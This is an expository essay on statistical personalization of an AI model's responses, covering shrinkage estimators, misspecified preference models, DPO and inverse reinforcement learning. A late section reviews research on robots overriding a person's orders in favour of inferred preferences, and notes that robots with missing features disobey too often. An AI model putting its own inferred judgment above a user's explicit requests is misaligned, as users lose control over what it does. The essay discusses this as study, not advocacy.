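In *Optimal Model Averaging*, Grimberg, Hartley and colleagues (2021) ask when mixing in someone else's average improves an estimate made from one's own data. If the individual estimate is noisy, some mixing always reduces the expected squared error, but the weight on the other average must be less than twice its best value. With sixteen observations in the running example, the best weight on the default is 0.2, so any weight between 0 and 0.4 improves on full personalization. Personalization strengths between 0.6 and 1 therefore beat both the default and full personalization.

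Shrinking an individual estimate too far toward another average can make it much less accurate when individual data are plentiful. In one example from Grimberg and colleagues, a person has 50 observations, and the other average is off by one standard deviation of a single observation. Giving the two equal weight makes the error nearly 13 times as large as using the person's own data alone. They also point out that the best weight depends on quantities that are usually unknown.

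In 1961, James and Stein, in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, showed that the estimates themselves contain enough information to choose a useful strength. For *k* users, each with an estimate that has normally distributed noise of variance *s*², their method sets

*w* = 1 − (*k* − 2)*s*² / (sum of the *k* squared predictions).

With at least three users, the expected total squared error is lower than with the plain estimates, whatever the users' true ideals are. With one or two, no method can do at least as well as the plain estimates for every possible set of true ideals and better for some.

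For example, if an assistant has two observations for each of 100 users, the noise variance is 8, and the squared predictions average about 12, of which 4 comes from real differences between users and 8 from noise. The formula gives a strength of 1 − 98 × 8/1,200, or 0.35, close to the best value of 1/3. The assistant doesn't need to know in advance how much users really differ, because it can estimate this by subtracting the noise from the total spread.

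The James-Stein method's gain over full personalization is largest when users are close to the default and shrinks as they move away from it. The method isn't guaranteed to beat the default, however. If all 100 users had an ideal of exactly 5, the default would lose nothing, while the James-Stein method would lose an average of 0.16 per user, still far less than the loss of 8 from full personalization.

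It also doesn't protect every user. Even at the best strength, about 39% of users in the running example get a worse response than the default after two observations, and 25% do after sixteen. Users near the average are most at risk. Someone whose ideal is 6 benefits only from answers between 5 and 7, while someone whose ideal is 8 benefits from any answer above 5.

A hierarchical model can set a different strength for each user. It treats users' ideals as draws from a population and estimates the population's mean and variance from everyone's data. A user's strength is the population variance divided by the sum of that variance and the noise variance of the user's own estimate. In the running example, this gives 0.2 to a newcomer with one observation and 0.8 to someone with sixteen. The calculation is the same as for the Bayesian posterior mean, but with a prior estimated from the data.

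### A test on batting averages

Baseball is a good test of shrinkage because later results show which estimates were right. Efron and Morris (1975) applied shrinkage to batting averages, the share of a player's attempts that produce a hit, in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations*. Brown (2008) ran a larger test in *In-Season Prediction of Batting Averages*, using 567 players' records from the first three months of the 2005 season to predict their averages for the rest of it.

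Predicting that each player would repeat his own average did worst. Predicting the overall mean for everyone had 0.852 times the error of that method, and James–Stein shrinkage had 0.525 times. So ignoring the individual records was better than relying on them fully, but giving them partial weight was better still, as in the running example with two observations.

However, two of the more elaborate methods did slightly worse than the overall mean, with errors of 0.884 (a hierarchical model) and 0.902. Both assumed that players' abilities follow a bell curve and are unrelated to how often they bat. But the players were a mix of pitchers, who mostly hit badly, and other players, and better hitters batted more often. The two methods gave most weight to the frequent batters, whose averages were close together, so they underestimated how much players differ and shrank the estimates too far. A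 hierarchical model of an assistant's users could make the same mistake if the most active users had unusually similar tastes.

When Brown analyzed pitchers and other players separately, each group's mean predicted about as well as the shrunken estimates. For non-pitchers, the group mean had an error of 0.378, compared with 0.359 for James–Stein shrinkage, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Knowing whether a player was a pitcher already provided much of the predictive information in his individual record. With one month of data, the group means were the best predictors. With five months, non-pitchers' personal averages were nearly as good as their group mean, and some shrinkage methods were noticeably better than either.

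### Shrinkage does not detect bias

The James–Stein formula removes noise of a known size, but it can't separate bias from real differences between users and the default. Suppose again that the assistant has two observations per user and overestimates everyone by 2.5. The squared predictions now average 18.25. Subtracting a noise variance of 8 leaves 10.25, which includes the bias but is counted as real variation, so the formula gives a strength of about 0.56. The true slope is 0.22, so any strength above 0.44 does harm, and the average loss rises to about 5.3.

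Common versions of the method, including the one in the baseball test, shrink toward the average of the estimates instead of a fixed default. That would be worse here because the assistant would pull everyone toward the average estimate of 7.5 and keep the whole bias, for a loss of about 8.9.

A developer can avoid this by estimating the slope from outcomes, comparing predictions with what a sample of users wanted. The slope then reflects bias as well as noise, but only if the outcome measure doesn't share the bias. If the developer infers what users wanted from the same clicks or ratings that misled the assistant, the slope will look better than it is.

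### When is it optimal to use only one's own data?

The running example favors a compromise at every sample size, but a theorem about machine learning seems to favor the extremes. *Minimax Estimation for Personalized Federated Learning* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023, not the team that analyzed PRISM) studies settings in which many participants, such as phones or hospitals, learn together without pooling their raw data. The participants can train one shared model, or each can train a model only on its own data. According to the theorem, the shared model is optimal when the participants differ by less than a certain threshold, and purely individual training is optimal when they differ by more.

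Suppose there are *m* users with *n* observations each, and let *R* be the distance between a user's true parameters and the average user's. Leaving out constant factors, individual training has an expected squared error of 1/*n*, and the shared model has an error of 1/(*mn*) + *R*². The first term is noise, which is small because the model learns from everyone's data, and the second is the error from treating different users alike. The two methods are about equally accurate when *R*² is around 1/*n*. In the running example, the differences between users contribute 4 and the noise in individual estimates contributes 16/*n*, so the two are equal at four observations.

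A method is "optimal" here in the minimax sense: its worst-case error, over all problems with a given amount of difference between users, shrinks at the fastest rate any method can guarantee. That rate is 1/(*mn*) plus the smaller of 1/*n* and *R*². It ignores constant factors, so a method with twice the smallest possible error at every sample size would still be optimal.

In the running example, partial shrinkage at most halves the loss compared with the better of the default and the individual estimate. Halving the loss would matter a great deal to users, but a constant factor doesn't change the rate. At the best shrinkage strength, the loss is the product of the default's loss and the individual estimate's loss, divided by their sum, which is never less than half of the smaller one. With four observations, shrinkage reduces the loss from 4 to 2, the largest possible proportional gain.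 With sixteen, it reduces the loss only from 1 to 0.8.

Chen and colleagues call their result an "approximate alternative" and determine the threshold only up to a constant. They also prove that training a shared model and then fine-tuning it on each participant's data is optimal under additional conditions. A developer could train both kinds of model, test them and keep the better one. This is straightforward when there are right answers to test against, but much harder when testing whether a response suited someone.

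Partial shrinkage can also be minimax optimal. In *The Effect of Personalization in FedProx*, Yu, He and colleagues (2024) analyze a method that trains individual models but penalizes each for its squared distance from a shared one. A penalty weight λ of zero gives individual training, and a very large λ gives the shared model. In a simple case like the running example, the personalization strength is 1/(1 + λ), so λ = 2 gives the strength of 1/3 that is best with two observations. Yu and colleagues prove that, for a standard class of well-behaved loss functions, a suitable λ achieves the best possible rate however much users differ, so the rate is never worse than that of individual training. They warn that a badly chosen λ can reduce accuracy. The right choice depends on *R*, which a developer would have to estimate.

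In both analyses, the target is the parameter value that best fits the process generating a user's data, so individual training gets arbitrarily close to it as *n* grows. For an assistant, that value may not be what the user wants. With the bias of 2.5, for example, full personalization does worse than the average however large *n* is.

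## Does more data about the user correct a wrong model?

More data removes estimation error, but it does not correct a constant bias or most other mistakes built into a preference model.

Suppose a user wants answers at level 8 when working at a desk and at level 2 when reading on a phone. The assistant's model leaves out the device and treats the observed levels as random variation around one ideal level. If 80% of conversations happen at the desk, the assistant's estimate approaches 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.8 with more data, which is not what the user wants on either device.

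### Where a wrong model settles

The 6.8 is the model's pseudo-true value, the parameter value whose distribution is closest to the true one in Kullback–Leibler divergence. As data accumulate, the average log-likelihood of each parameter value approaches a constant minus its divergence from the truth. The value with the smallest divergence therefore ends up with the highest likelihood, and the posterior odds against any distinctly worse value grow exponentially.

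The classic result for maximum likelihood, which picks the parameter value that makes the data most probable, is in Halbert White's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (Econometrica, 1982). Berk showed in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (1966) that a Bayesian posterior ends up confined to a set of one or more parameter values, and may never settle on one of them.

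For example, suppose an assistant recognizes only two types of user, those who want a short answer in 25% of conversations and those who want one in 75%. A user who wants one exactly half the time fits both types equally well. Each conversation multiplies the odds by three in favor of one type, so an assistant that starts with even odds is 99.6% sure of a type once five more conversations have favored it than the other. Leads of any size keep occurring for both types, so the assistant keeps switching between being nearly certain of one and nearly certain of the other, however much data it collects.

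### Confidence in the wrong value

The posterior usually narrows around a single pseudo-true value. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012) proved in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* that in that case the posterior has the right center but generally the wrong width, because its width depends on the scatter the model assumes rather than the actual scatter, which determines the real uncertainty.

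In the desk-and-phone case, suppose the assistant assumes that readings have a standard deviation of 2 around a single level. Switching between devices raises the actual standard deviation to 3.1. An interval that should contain the pseudo-true value 95% of the time contains it only 79% of the time. If the model assumed too much scatter, the interval would be too wide instead. In extreme cases, coverage can be close to 0% or 100%.

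Statisticians can correct the interval's width with the "sandwich" formula, which uses the observed scatter, but the corrected interval still describes the uncertainty about 6.8. After 100 conversations, the uncorrected interval runs from about 6.4 to 7.2 and the corrected one from about 6.2 to 7.4, so neither contains 8 or 2.

In *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026) ask when a decision maker who cares about the true value should act on the pseudo-true one. They assume unlimited data, so the only uncertainty left is about the model. In the class of priors they study, the posterior for the true value concentrates on the pseudo-true value only if the decision maker initially believes that the misspecification is negligible, and still believes that it is as small as possible when the data show that the model is badly wrong. Small changes to such a prior can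 prevent this concentration.

They also propose an interval that widens as the evidence conflicts more. Suppose a user's requests, saved answers and ratings point to levels 5, 7 and 9. With equal weights, the pseudo-true value is 7. If the levels were 1, 7 and 13, the pseudo-true value would still be 7, but the interval would be three times as wide. This is a sensible way to express doubt about a preference model, although it can't reveal an error that all the sources share, because three sources that each overstate the user's ideal by 3 would still agree with one another.

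### When a wrong model cannot lose

A wrong model can still be useful. In the long run, it does at least as well as the default on average if three conditions hold:

- The developer fits it by minimizing the loss that matters to users.
- The data come from the same mix of situations in which the assistant will use it.
- Some setting of its parameters reproduces the default.

With unlimited data, the fitting procedure finds the setting with the lowest average loss. The default is one of the settings, so the chosen one can't have a higher average loss than the default, even if the model is wrong. Choosing the personalization strength *w* from measured outcomes is an example, since *w* = 0 gives the default. The guarantee covers the average over users and conversations, so some users may still be worse off.

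*Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to fit a model with limited data. One fits the model by maximum likelihood and then optimizes the decision, while the direct method fits the model to minimize the loss from the decisions it recommends. Under standard conditions, the direct method's loss exceeds the lowest loss the model can achieve by an amount that shrinks at least as fast as the square root of the number of parameters divided by the number of observations. A model with four times as many parameters may therefore need four times as much data for the same guarantee.

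Maximum likelihood also converges, but to the decision implied by the pseudo-true value. That can stay worse than the result of fitting to the decision, however much data arrives. When the model is nearly right, maximum likelihood makes better use of limited data and is less likely to produce very bad decisions. Fitting to the decision therefore makes most sense when the model is clearly wrong and data are plentiful.

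### When the default is not an option

Suppose personalization means choosing between a brief style at level 1 and a thorough style at level 9. Users' ideals average 5 with a standard deviation of 2, as before. Even an assistant that always picks the style closer to the user's ideal has an average loss of 7.2, compared with 4 for the default. Adding the default as a third style would reduce the loss to 1.3.

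An assistant that always receives a written profile may have this problem too, because there may be no wording of the profile that makes it respond as it would have without one.

### When the situation changes

The one-level model of the desk-and-phone user meets all three conditions as long as the mix of devices stays the same. It can represent the default, and its estimate of 6.8 minimizes the average squared loss. An answer at 6.8 has a loss of 1.44 at the desk and 23.04 on the phone. The default at 5 is 3 levels off on both devices, so its loss is always 9.

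| Share of phone use | Loss at 6.8 | Default's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.76 | 9 |
| 35% | 9.00 | 9 |
| 80% | 18.72 | 9 |

If the user starts a job that involves a lot of travel and phone use rises to 80%, the personalized answers have more than twice the default's loss. The user's preferences haven't changed, and the assistant may have estimated the old average perfectly.

Statisticians call this covariate shift. Some inputs become more or less common, but the relation between input and outcome stays the same. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, proved that if the model is right, ordinary maximum likelihood on the old data is as good as any method, up to a constant factor, for a broad class of models.

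Suppose a model estimates a separate level for each device from 50 conversations, 40 at the desk and 10 on the phone, and the readings have a standard deviation of 4. Its average loss is 0.64 in the old mix and 1.36 in the new one, because more of the new conversations are on the phone, where the model has less data. Both losses fall toward zero as the model gets more data.

If the model is wrong, reweighting the old data can help. Ge and colleagues show that this is the best possible approach in certain worst cases. In the example, each phone conversation would count four times and each desk conversation a quarter, which moves the estimate from 6.8 to 3.2 and brings the loss in the new mix back to 5.76. However, the developer has to know the new mix, and putting heavy weights on a few conversations makes the estimate noisier, so it takes 3.25 times as many conversations to match the precision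 of the unweighted estimate. Reweighting also wouldn't work if the user had never used a phone before, because the old data would contain no phone conversations.

### When preferences change

Old data can also mislead when the user has changed. Suppose someone who wanted level 8 now wants level 3, and the assistant averages everything it has observed. Right after the change, its loss is 25, compared with 4 for the default. If it has 4 old observations, it needs 6 new ones to match the default's loss. If it has 40, it needs 60. A long history protects against noise but makes the assistant slower to adapt when the user changes.

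Gradual change has a similar effect. As a user learns a subject over 100 conversations, their ideal might fall steadily from 8 to 3. If readings have a standard deviation of 4, an average over all 100 conversations has an expected loss of about 6.5 for the next one, again worse than the default's 4. Using only the last 23 conversations reduces the loss to about 1.1. This window is the best at this rate of change because a shorter one would be too noisy and a longer one too out of date. For a user whose tastes are stable, the full history would work better.

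### When the developer fits the wrong loss

Suppose a user wants level 4 in 70% of conversations and level 10 in the rest, in no predictable pattern, and the loss is now the distance between the answer and the ideal, not its square. The assistant models the user's wishes with a bell curve. Maximum likelihood centers the curve on the mean, 5.8, and the assistant answers there, for an average loss of 2.52. The default of 5 has an average loss of 2.2. If the developer had fitted the curve to minimize the loss, the assistant would have answered at 4, for an average loss of 1.8, even though a curve centered on 4 describes the user less accurately.

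*Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization* (2026) shows the same trade-off in experiments with methods that predict costs using a linear model and then plan transport routes. A method trained on the decisions it would make did at least as well as one that predicted costs more accurately. The first method's losses also rose less steeply than those of the other methods as the true costs became less linear.

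The error can be enormous when a decision depends on rare events. In *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2015) point out that a bell curve can match a distribution's mean and standard deviation and still understate the chance of an event six standard deviations from the mean by a factor of about 14 million. They concede that this case is extreme and that a moderate amount of data would reveal the error. Subtler differences in the tails are harder to detect, which matters if an assistant has to judge how likely a user is to misunderstand a dangerous instruction.

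Wrong-loss problems also affect a common way of training language models. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts a model to fit people's choices between pairs of responses, without training a separate reward model. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO can leave a model worse than before, even with unlimited, correctly labeled data. If a developer used DPO to tune an assistant to one user, the original model would be the generic default.

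In one example, three responses have rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the original model picks each a third of the time. Adjusting the model's only parameter makes the first response more likely and the second less likely, or the reverse. Most of the data compare the first response with the third. People usually prefer the first, so DPO makes it more likely, which also makes the second response, the best of the three, less likely.

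If all the comparisons are of this kind and the penalty for departing from the original model has a weight of 10, the probability of the best response falls from 33% to 30% and the average reward falls from 2 to 1.97. If the data instead compared the first response with the second, the average reward would rise to 2.02. DPO could have kept the original model in both cases, but it fits choices instead of maximizing reward. Gopalan and colleagues add auxiliary variables that relax the constraint, and their version matched people's preferences better than ordinary DPO in tests on language models.

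When people's tastes differ, the choice of comparisons matters even more. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives an example about a survey question on buying electric cars, where modestly changing which answers are compared changes the answer DPO would rank first. This, too, happens with unlimited data. Wrong assumptions about how people choose between responses also cause errors.

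Maximum likelihood may still be the right choice for a developer who suspects a mistake in the model. In *Misspecification-Averse Estimation*, Andrews, Li and Shang (2026) judge estimators by their worst-case loss, with a penalty that discounts data distributions far from the model's. By this criterion, maximum likelihood remains optimal in large samples under squared loss if the researcher has no further information about what might be wrong. To improve on it, the researcher must know which of the model's implications to trust.

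### When Bayesian inference never finds the best rule

In the cases so far, the model settles on the best-fitting value and the trouble is that this value gives poor answers. Grünwald and Langford (2004), in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, constructed a problem in which the best-fitting rule also makes the fewest mistakes, yet Bayesian inference never settles on it. (MDL, or minimum description length, is a related method that favors the rule giving the shortest description of the data.)

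The construction also applies to an assistant that predicts which of two responses a user will prefer. One rule, which could be the default, is wrong in a random 20% of cases. The assistant also has an infinite list of personal rules, each relying on a different personal cue. Each personal rule is wrong 30% of the time, because it is always right in the 40% of cases that are easy and right only half the time in the other 60%.

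After 100 cases, about 60 of them hard, a given personal rule has a perfect record with probability 2⁻⁶⁰. But the list of rules is infinite, so one with a perfect record is likely to turn up within roughly the first 2⁶⁰. The prior falls roughly in proportion to 1/*k* for the *k*th rule, so this lucky rule has a prior probability of around 2⁻⁶⁰. The default has made about 20 errors, so its likelihood is about 2⁻⁷². Leaving out smaller terms, the posterior favors the lucky rule by about 4,000 to 1.

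The lucky rule is then wrong in 30% of new cases. As its errors accumulate, another rule further down the list, with no errors so far, replaces it. This continues however much data arrives. At worst, the construction gives an error rate of almost 36% when the best rule's is 20%. Neither averaging over the posterior instead of picking the most probable rule nor giving the best rule a high prior probability, as long as it is below 1, solves the problem.

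The model is misspecified because it assumes that one rule is right except for random errors, which are equally likely whatever the other cues show. In fact, the other cues are informative, since they all agree in the easy cases. If the assumption were true, Bayesian inference would find the best rule.

The result requires an infinite set of rules, flexible enough to fit any record by luck. With a finite list, or another sufficiently simple set, Bayesian inference does settle on the best rule. The result also requires a prior that declines slowly, and a steeper decline makes the possible harm much smaller. Grünwald and Langford acknowledge that their way of turning yes-or-no rules into probabilities is uncommon in Bayesian practice. Letting the model mix rules can restore convergence, but the resulting mixture may make more errors than the best single rule.

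A simpler remedy is to choose the rule with the lowest upper bound on its error rate. If *P* is a rule's prior probability and *m* the number of cases, Grünwald and Langford's score is

observed error rate + √[(ln(1/*P*) + ln *m*) / 2*m*].

After 100 cases, the lucky rule has an error rate of 0 and a penalty of 0.48, for a score of 0.48. The default, with a prior probability of one half, has an error rate of 0.20 and a penalty of 0.16, for a score of 0.36. The method chooses the default because its score is lower. Grünwald and Langford prove that this method approaches the lowest achievable error rate for every data distribution and every prior that gives each rule some probability. In a related regression problem, giving the data less weight is enough to restore good predictions.

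## What if people do not choose the way the model assumes?

An assistant can see what users ask for, pick and skip, but it has to infer what they want. Its preference model therefore needs a choice rule, which is an assumption about how wants lead to choices. If the rule is wrong, the assistant can infer the wrong wants even from a long and accurate record of what a user did.

### Working backwards from choices

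The most common choice rule is noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality. It assumes that people usually pick the better option and that their big mistakes are rarer than their small ones. The probability of choosing option *a* is proportional to

exp(*V*(*a*)/β),

where *V*(*a*) is the option's value to the person and β measures the noise. With β near zero, the person always picks the best option. With a very large β, the person picks at random.

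In the running example, an answer's value is minus its loss. Suppose a user whose ideal is 4 chooses between answers at 3 and 7, which have losses of 1 and 9. If β is 8, the user picks the shorter answer 73% of the time. If β is known, an assistant can infer from that rate that the losses differ by 8, which is true only for an ideal of 4.

If the user could pick any level, their choices would form a bell curve around the ideal with a variance of β/2 (ignoring the ends of the scale). The readings in the running example have a standard deviation of 2, which corresponds to a β of 8, so the example already assumes noisy rationality.

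Inverse reinforcement learning extends this reasoning to sequences of actions. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behavior that earns a high score under a given reward function, which scores outcomes. Inverse reinforcement learning works backward from observed behavior to a reward function that explains it. It therefore also requires a choice rule, as well as assumptions about what each action leads to and how much the person cares about later rewards.

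### Which wrong choice rules are harmless?

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Skalse and Abate worked out how far people can depart from the standard choice rules before the inferred reward becomes unreliable. They assume unlimited data, so any error comes from assuming the wrong choice rule. They judge the inferred reward by two standards. The weaker one requires it to favor the same best behavior as the true reward, and the stronger one requires it to rank all possible ways of behaving in the same order as the true reward does.

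Noisy rationality does well by the weaker standard because it identifies the best behavior whenever people take every action at least occasionally and take the best ones most often. Suppose a user picks the best of three answers 60% of the time and each of the other two 20% of the time, even though one of those two is much worse than the other. An assistant that assumes noisy rationality will find the best answer but conclude that the other two are equally good. If the best answer becomes unavailable, the assistant has no basis for choosing between the other two.

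By the stronger standard, noisy rationality is robust only to a wrong β. This mistake multiplies all the inferred values by the same factor, so their order stays the same. But this holds only if the model is free to make preferences stronger or weaker. The assistant in the example above assumes that loss grows with the square of the distance. If it also wrongly assumed a β of 16, it would infer an ideal of 3 instead of 4. It could avoid this error by using choices between several pairs of answers to estimate both the ideal and how steeply the loss rises.

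A model that assumes people always choose the best option tolerates no departures. A third common rule, maximal causal entropy, assumes people balance reward against keeping their behavior random. By the stronger standard, it tolerates only a wrong setting for that balance. None of the three rules tolerates a wrong discount rate, which determines how much later rewards count, or wrong assumptions about the results of actions.

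### How small errors can cause large ones

These results treat two reward functions as either matching or not. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance is 0 if both rank all behavior in the same order, 1 if the orders are opposite, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. Skalse and Abate proved that an almost correct discount rate does not guarantee an almost correct ranking, although they had supposed a year earlier that it would lead to one.

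One of their theorems covers every choice rule in which behavior changes smoothly with the reward, including noisy rationality. If people's behavior differs even slightly from what the rule predicts, the inferred ranking can be almost the reverse of the true one, because people who barely care about a choice behave almost the same whichever option they prefer. In the running example, a user with an ideal of 4.99 picks the answer at 3 over the answer at 7 50.25% of the time, and a user with an ideal of 5.01 does so 49.75% of the time, so a tiny error in the choice rule is enough to mistake one user for the other.

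This is less alarming than it sounds, because giving the user at 4.99 the longer answer instead of the shorter one adds only 0.08 to the loss. The distance measure doesn't reflect how small this difference is because it rescales every reward function to the same size.

The results on discounting are harder to dismiss. Suppose a user can take a ready-made answer, worth 0, or work through a tutorial that takes effort worth −8.5 today and brings a benefit worth 10 tomorrow. If tomorrow counts 0.9 times as much as today, the tutorial is worth −8.5 + 9 = 0.5, so the user tends to choose it. An assistant can infer only this total from the user's choices. If it assumes a discount factor of 0.89, it could explain the same choices by supposing that the tutorial brings pleasure worth 89.5 today and harm worth −100 tomorrow, because 89.5 − 89 is also 0.5. But at the true discount factor of 0.9, those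 values add up to −0.5, which makes the tutorial worse than the ready-made answer.

Skalse and Abate prove that in nearly any environment, a learner with a slightly wrong discount rate can't be sure of getting within 0.5 of the true reward function, however small the error. Its inferences may therefore be no better than an unrelated ranking. The same is true if it is slightly wrong about the effects of actions. In one of their examples, an agent moves around a grid with a slippery floor, where two reward functions give identical average rewards for every move. On a firm floor, one of them rewards going right and the other rewards going left. Someone who watched the agent only on the slippery floor could not tell which reward function it had.

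These are worst-case results, so a single pair of reward functions that the learner could confuse is enough to rule out a guarantee. Skalse and Abate point out that the problem may disappear if the learner can exclude some reward functions in advance. In the tutorial example, the wrong explanation assumes feelings about ten times as strong as the real ones, so an assistant whose prior made such strong feelings unlikely would probably reject it. Someone would still have to check that the prior doesn't also exclude what the user really wants.

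### When a better model of people does help

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They measure the error in the choice rule by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between how people behave and how the model predicts they behave, and the error in the inferred reward by the squared distance between the true and estimated parameters.

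Hong and colleagues begin with a negative result. When actions vary continuously, for any set of observations, people could behave in a way that is very close to the model and makes those observations the most likely ones, yet leads to a huge error in the inferred reward. To construct this behavior, they change how people act at exactly the actions in the data. Real people are unlikely to deviate from a model in such a targeted way.

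The positive result assumes that the choice probabilities are strongly log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of any choice's probability curves downward by at least some constant *c* as the preference parameters vary. Roughly, an option that becomes less attractive as a preference grows can't become more attractive again as the preference grows further. The average squared error in the inferred parameters is then at most 2/*c* times the divergence, so improving the model of how people behave lowers the limit on the error.

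The running example shows how loose this limit can be. Suppose users choose between answers at 3 and 7, and the display nudges everyone toward the longer one. A user whose ideal is 5 then picks the longer answer 60% of the time instead of 50%, a divergence of 0.02. An assistant that doesn't know about the nudge infers an ideal of 5.4, for a loss of only 0.16. But *c* is about 0.0045 for ideals between 0 and 10, so the theorem guarantees only that the loss is below about 9, more than twice the default's average loss of 4. The constant is so small because users near the ends of the scale pick the same answer almost every time, so their choices provide little information about how extreme their tastes are.

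Hong and colleagues also simulated people trying to reach a goal in three grid worlds while avoiding lava. Some of the simulated people underestimated how often they would slip, and others cared too little about later rewards. The inferred value of the goal was close to correct when the model was nearly right, and it became gradually less accurate as these biases grew.

The researchers then collected data from 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, so a learner that assumed near-perfect play would misjudge where they were trying to land. As the researchers moved the learner's model from near-perfect play toward the way these people played, the learner estimated the pad's position more accurately. However, they compared the model with a program trained to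 imitate the players, not with the players themselves.

Skalse and Abate criticize this work for assuming that only one reward function fits the data best and for leaving it unclear how often log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which log-concavity fails. Skalse and Abate also object that two reward functions can have similar parameters but rank behavior in opposite orders. This matters less when there is a single trait to learn, such as a user's ideal level of detail, because the squared distance is then the loss itself. Each experiment had only one such unknown, so the experiments provide little evidence about the harder case of an assistant that has to weigh many qualities of a response against each other.

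### Options the user never saw

A choice is evidence of what a person prefers only relative to the alternatives they considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because she doesn't notice the cheaper, larger pack beside it. A robot that assumes she saw both will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

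A mistake about which options the user saw can reverse the inference. Suppose a user whose ideal level is 2 sees drafts at levels 6 and 9 and picks the one at 6. If the assistant's records wrongly list the options as 3, 4 and 6, the assistant will infer that the user wants long answers. Answering at 6 from then on would give a loss of 16, compared with 9 for the default.

In simulations by Freedman and colleagues, robots inferred preferences from demonstrations by simulated people in small grid worlds. The median loss was zero for every kind of mistake they tested about the available options. The average loss is zero if the person would make the same choice from either the real or the assumed set of options, and each set is as likely to be the real one as the assumed one.

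The average harm was 2.06 points of reward when the best option was one the person couldn't choose and the robot also overlooked some of the options the person did have, as in the example with the three drafts. It was 0.23 points when the robot's list included all the real options and some others. In one case, the harm was almost 25 points. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest assuming too many options rather than too few. They chose the sets of options at random, so the averages don't show how often assistants would make each kind of mistake.

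### Follow the request or the inferred preference?

An assistant that has inferred what a user wants may have reason to depart from the user's literal request. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies this choice in a simple model. In each round, a person orders a robot to take one of several actions, and the robot can obey or do something else. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features. The person knows the weights but gives noisily rational orders, and the robot must learn the weights from those orders. A robot that always obeys is similar to a generic default.

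If the robot's model is right, acting on inferred preferences on average never does worse than obeying. The proof resembles the one for free information, with obeying in place of the default. The robot always obeys only if the person never makes mistakes. With a more erratic person, the robot eventually gains more from using its own judgment, but it takes longer to learn the person's preferences.

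The result changes if the robot's model lacks a feature that the person cares about. Suppose the desk-and-phone user from the previous section, who wants level 8 at the desk and level 2 on the phone, states a level with each request. These stated levels scatter around the current ideal with a standard deviation of 2, so an assistant that follows every request literally has an average loss of 4. With enough data, an assistant that takes the device into account has a loss close to zero. One that ignores the device settles on the pseudo-true value of 6.8 and has an average loss of 5.76, so the user would be better off with the literal assistant. If the stated levels varied more around the current ideal, with a variance above 5.76, even the assistant that ignores the device would do better than the literal one.

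Unnecessary features do much less damage. If the assistant also tracked the day of the week, it would need more data, but it would eventually learn that the day makes no difference.

Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with 10 actions per round and 10 relevant features. They drew the features and the person's weights at random from bell curves. Robots with extra features did better than obedient ones and eventually gained as much as a robot with the right model. Robots with missing features could do worse than obedient ones, and they disobeyed more often than they should have. Such a robot treats orders that depend on the missing feature as mistakes and overrides them. The researchers conclude that including too many features is much safer than including too few.

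They also propose a test for missing features. A robot that estimates the weights by maximum likelihood should agree with the first order it receives, as long as some set of weights would make that order the best choice. Suppose length is the only difference between three drafts that the model represents, and the model assumes that a user's liking rises or falls steadily with length. If the user picks the one of middle length, no weight on length can explain the choice, so the model must be missing something.

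In the test, the robot obeys the first ten orders. For each one, it checks whether it would have chosen the same action after seeing only that order. If it often disagrees, it keeps obeying. Otherwise, it starts to use its own judgment. In the simulations, this improved results for robots whose models were missing features and did not worsen long-run results for the others.

The test wouldn't help the desk-and-phone user. A model with a single ideal level can explain any one request, whether for level 2 or level 8, so the assistant would pass the test and still answer at 6.8. To catch the error, it would have to notice that the requests cluster around two levels. The simulated people also followed noisy rationality exactly, so the study doesn't cover cases where both the features and the choice rule are wrong.

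They also find that maximum likelihood leads to the same actions whatever β the robot assumes, while the optimal method, which also uses a prior, depends on getting β right. They suggest that this may be a reason to prefer maximum likelihood. In the running example, though, maximum likelihood does worse. After one reading of 9, it answers at 9 for any β. Its expected loss is 6, no better than the default's, while the Bayesian answer's is 2. Even if the Bayesian assistant thought the readings had a standard deviation of 1 instead of 2, it would answer at 8.2, with an expected loss of only 3.4.

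### People often prefer plans that do not help them more

Noisy rationality allows for mistakes but assumes that people choose what is good for them more often than not. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, September 2025) tested this assumption with 126 people, who answered math and trivia questions that took several steps to solve. For each of the 300 questions, language models had written two step-by-step plans. Participants first said which plan they thought would help them more. They then received one of the two at random and had three minutes to answer, using a calculator or a search tool.

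The researchers recorded 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts to follow a plan. They combined accuracy and speed into a measure of helpfulness, adjusted for each participant's skill. The plan most people preferred was also the more helpful one for 52% of the math questions and 55.7% of the trivia questions, compared with 50% for guessing.

These percentages probably understate how well people judge plans. Each plan had only about seven attempts, so chance sometimes determined which of the two appeared more helpful, and this pulls the agreement toward 50%. Balepur and colleagues also made a comparison that avoids this problem. Participants received their plans at random, so some got the plan they had chosen and others got the other one. The two groups were about equally fast and accurate. This also rules out the possibility that different plans help different people and each person knows which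 will help them. An assistant that predicted every choice perfectly and always supplied the preferred plan would have improved its users' speed and accuracy little or not at all.

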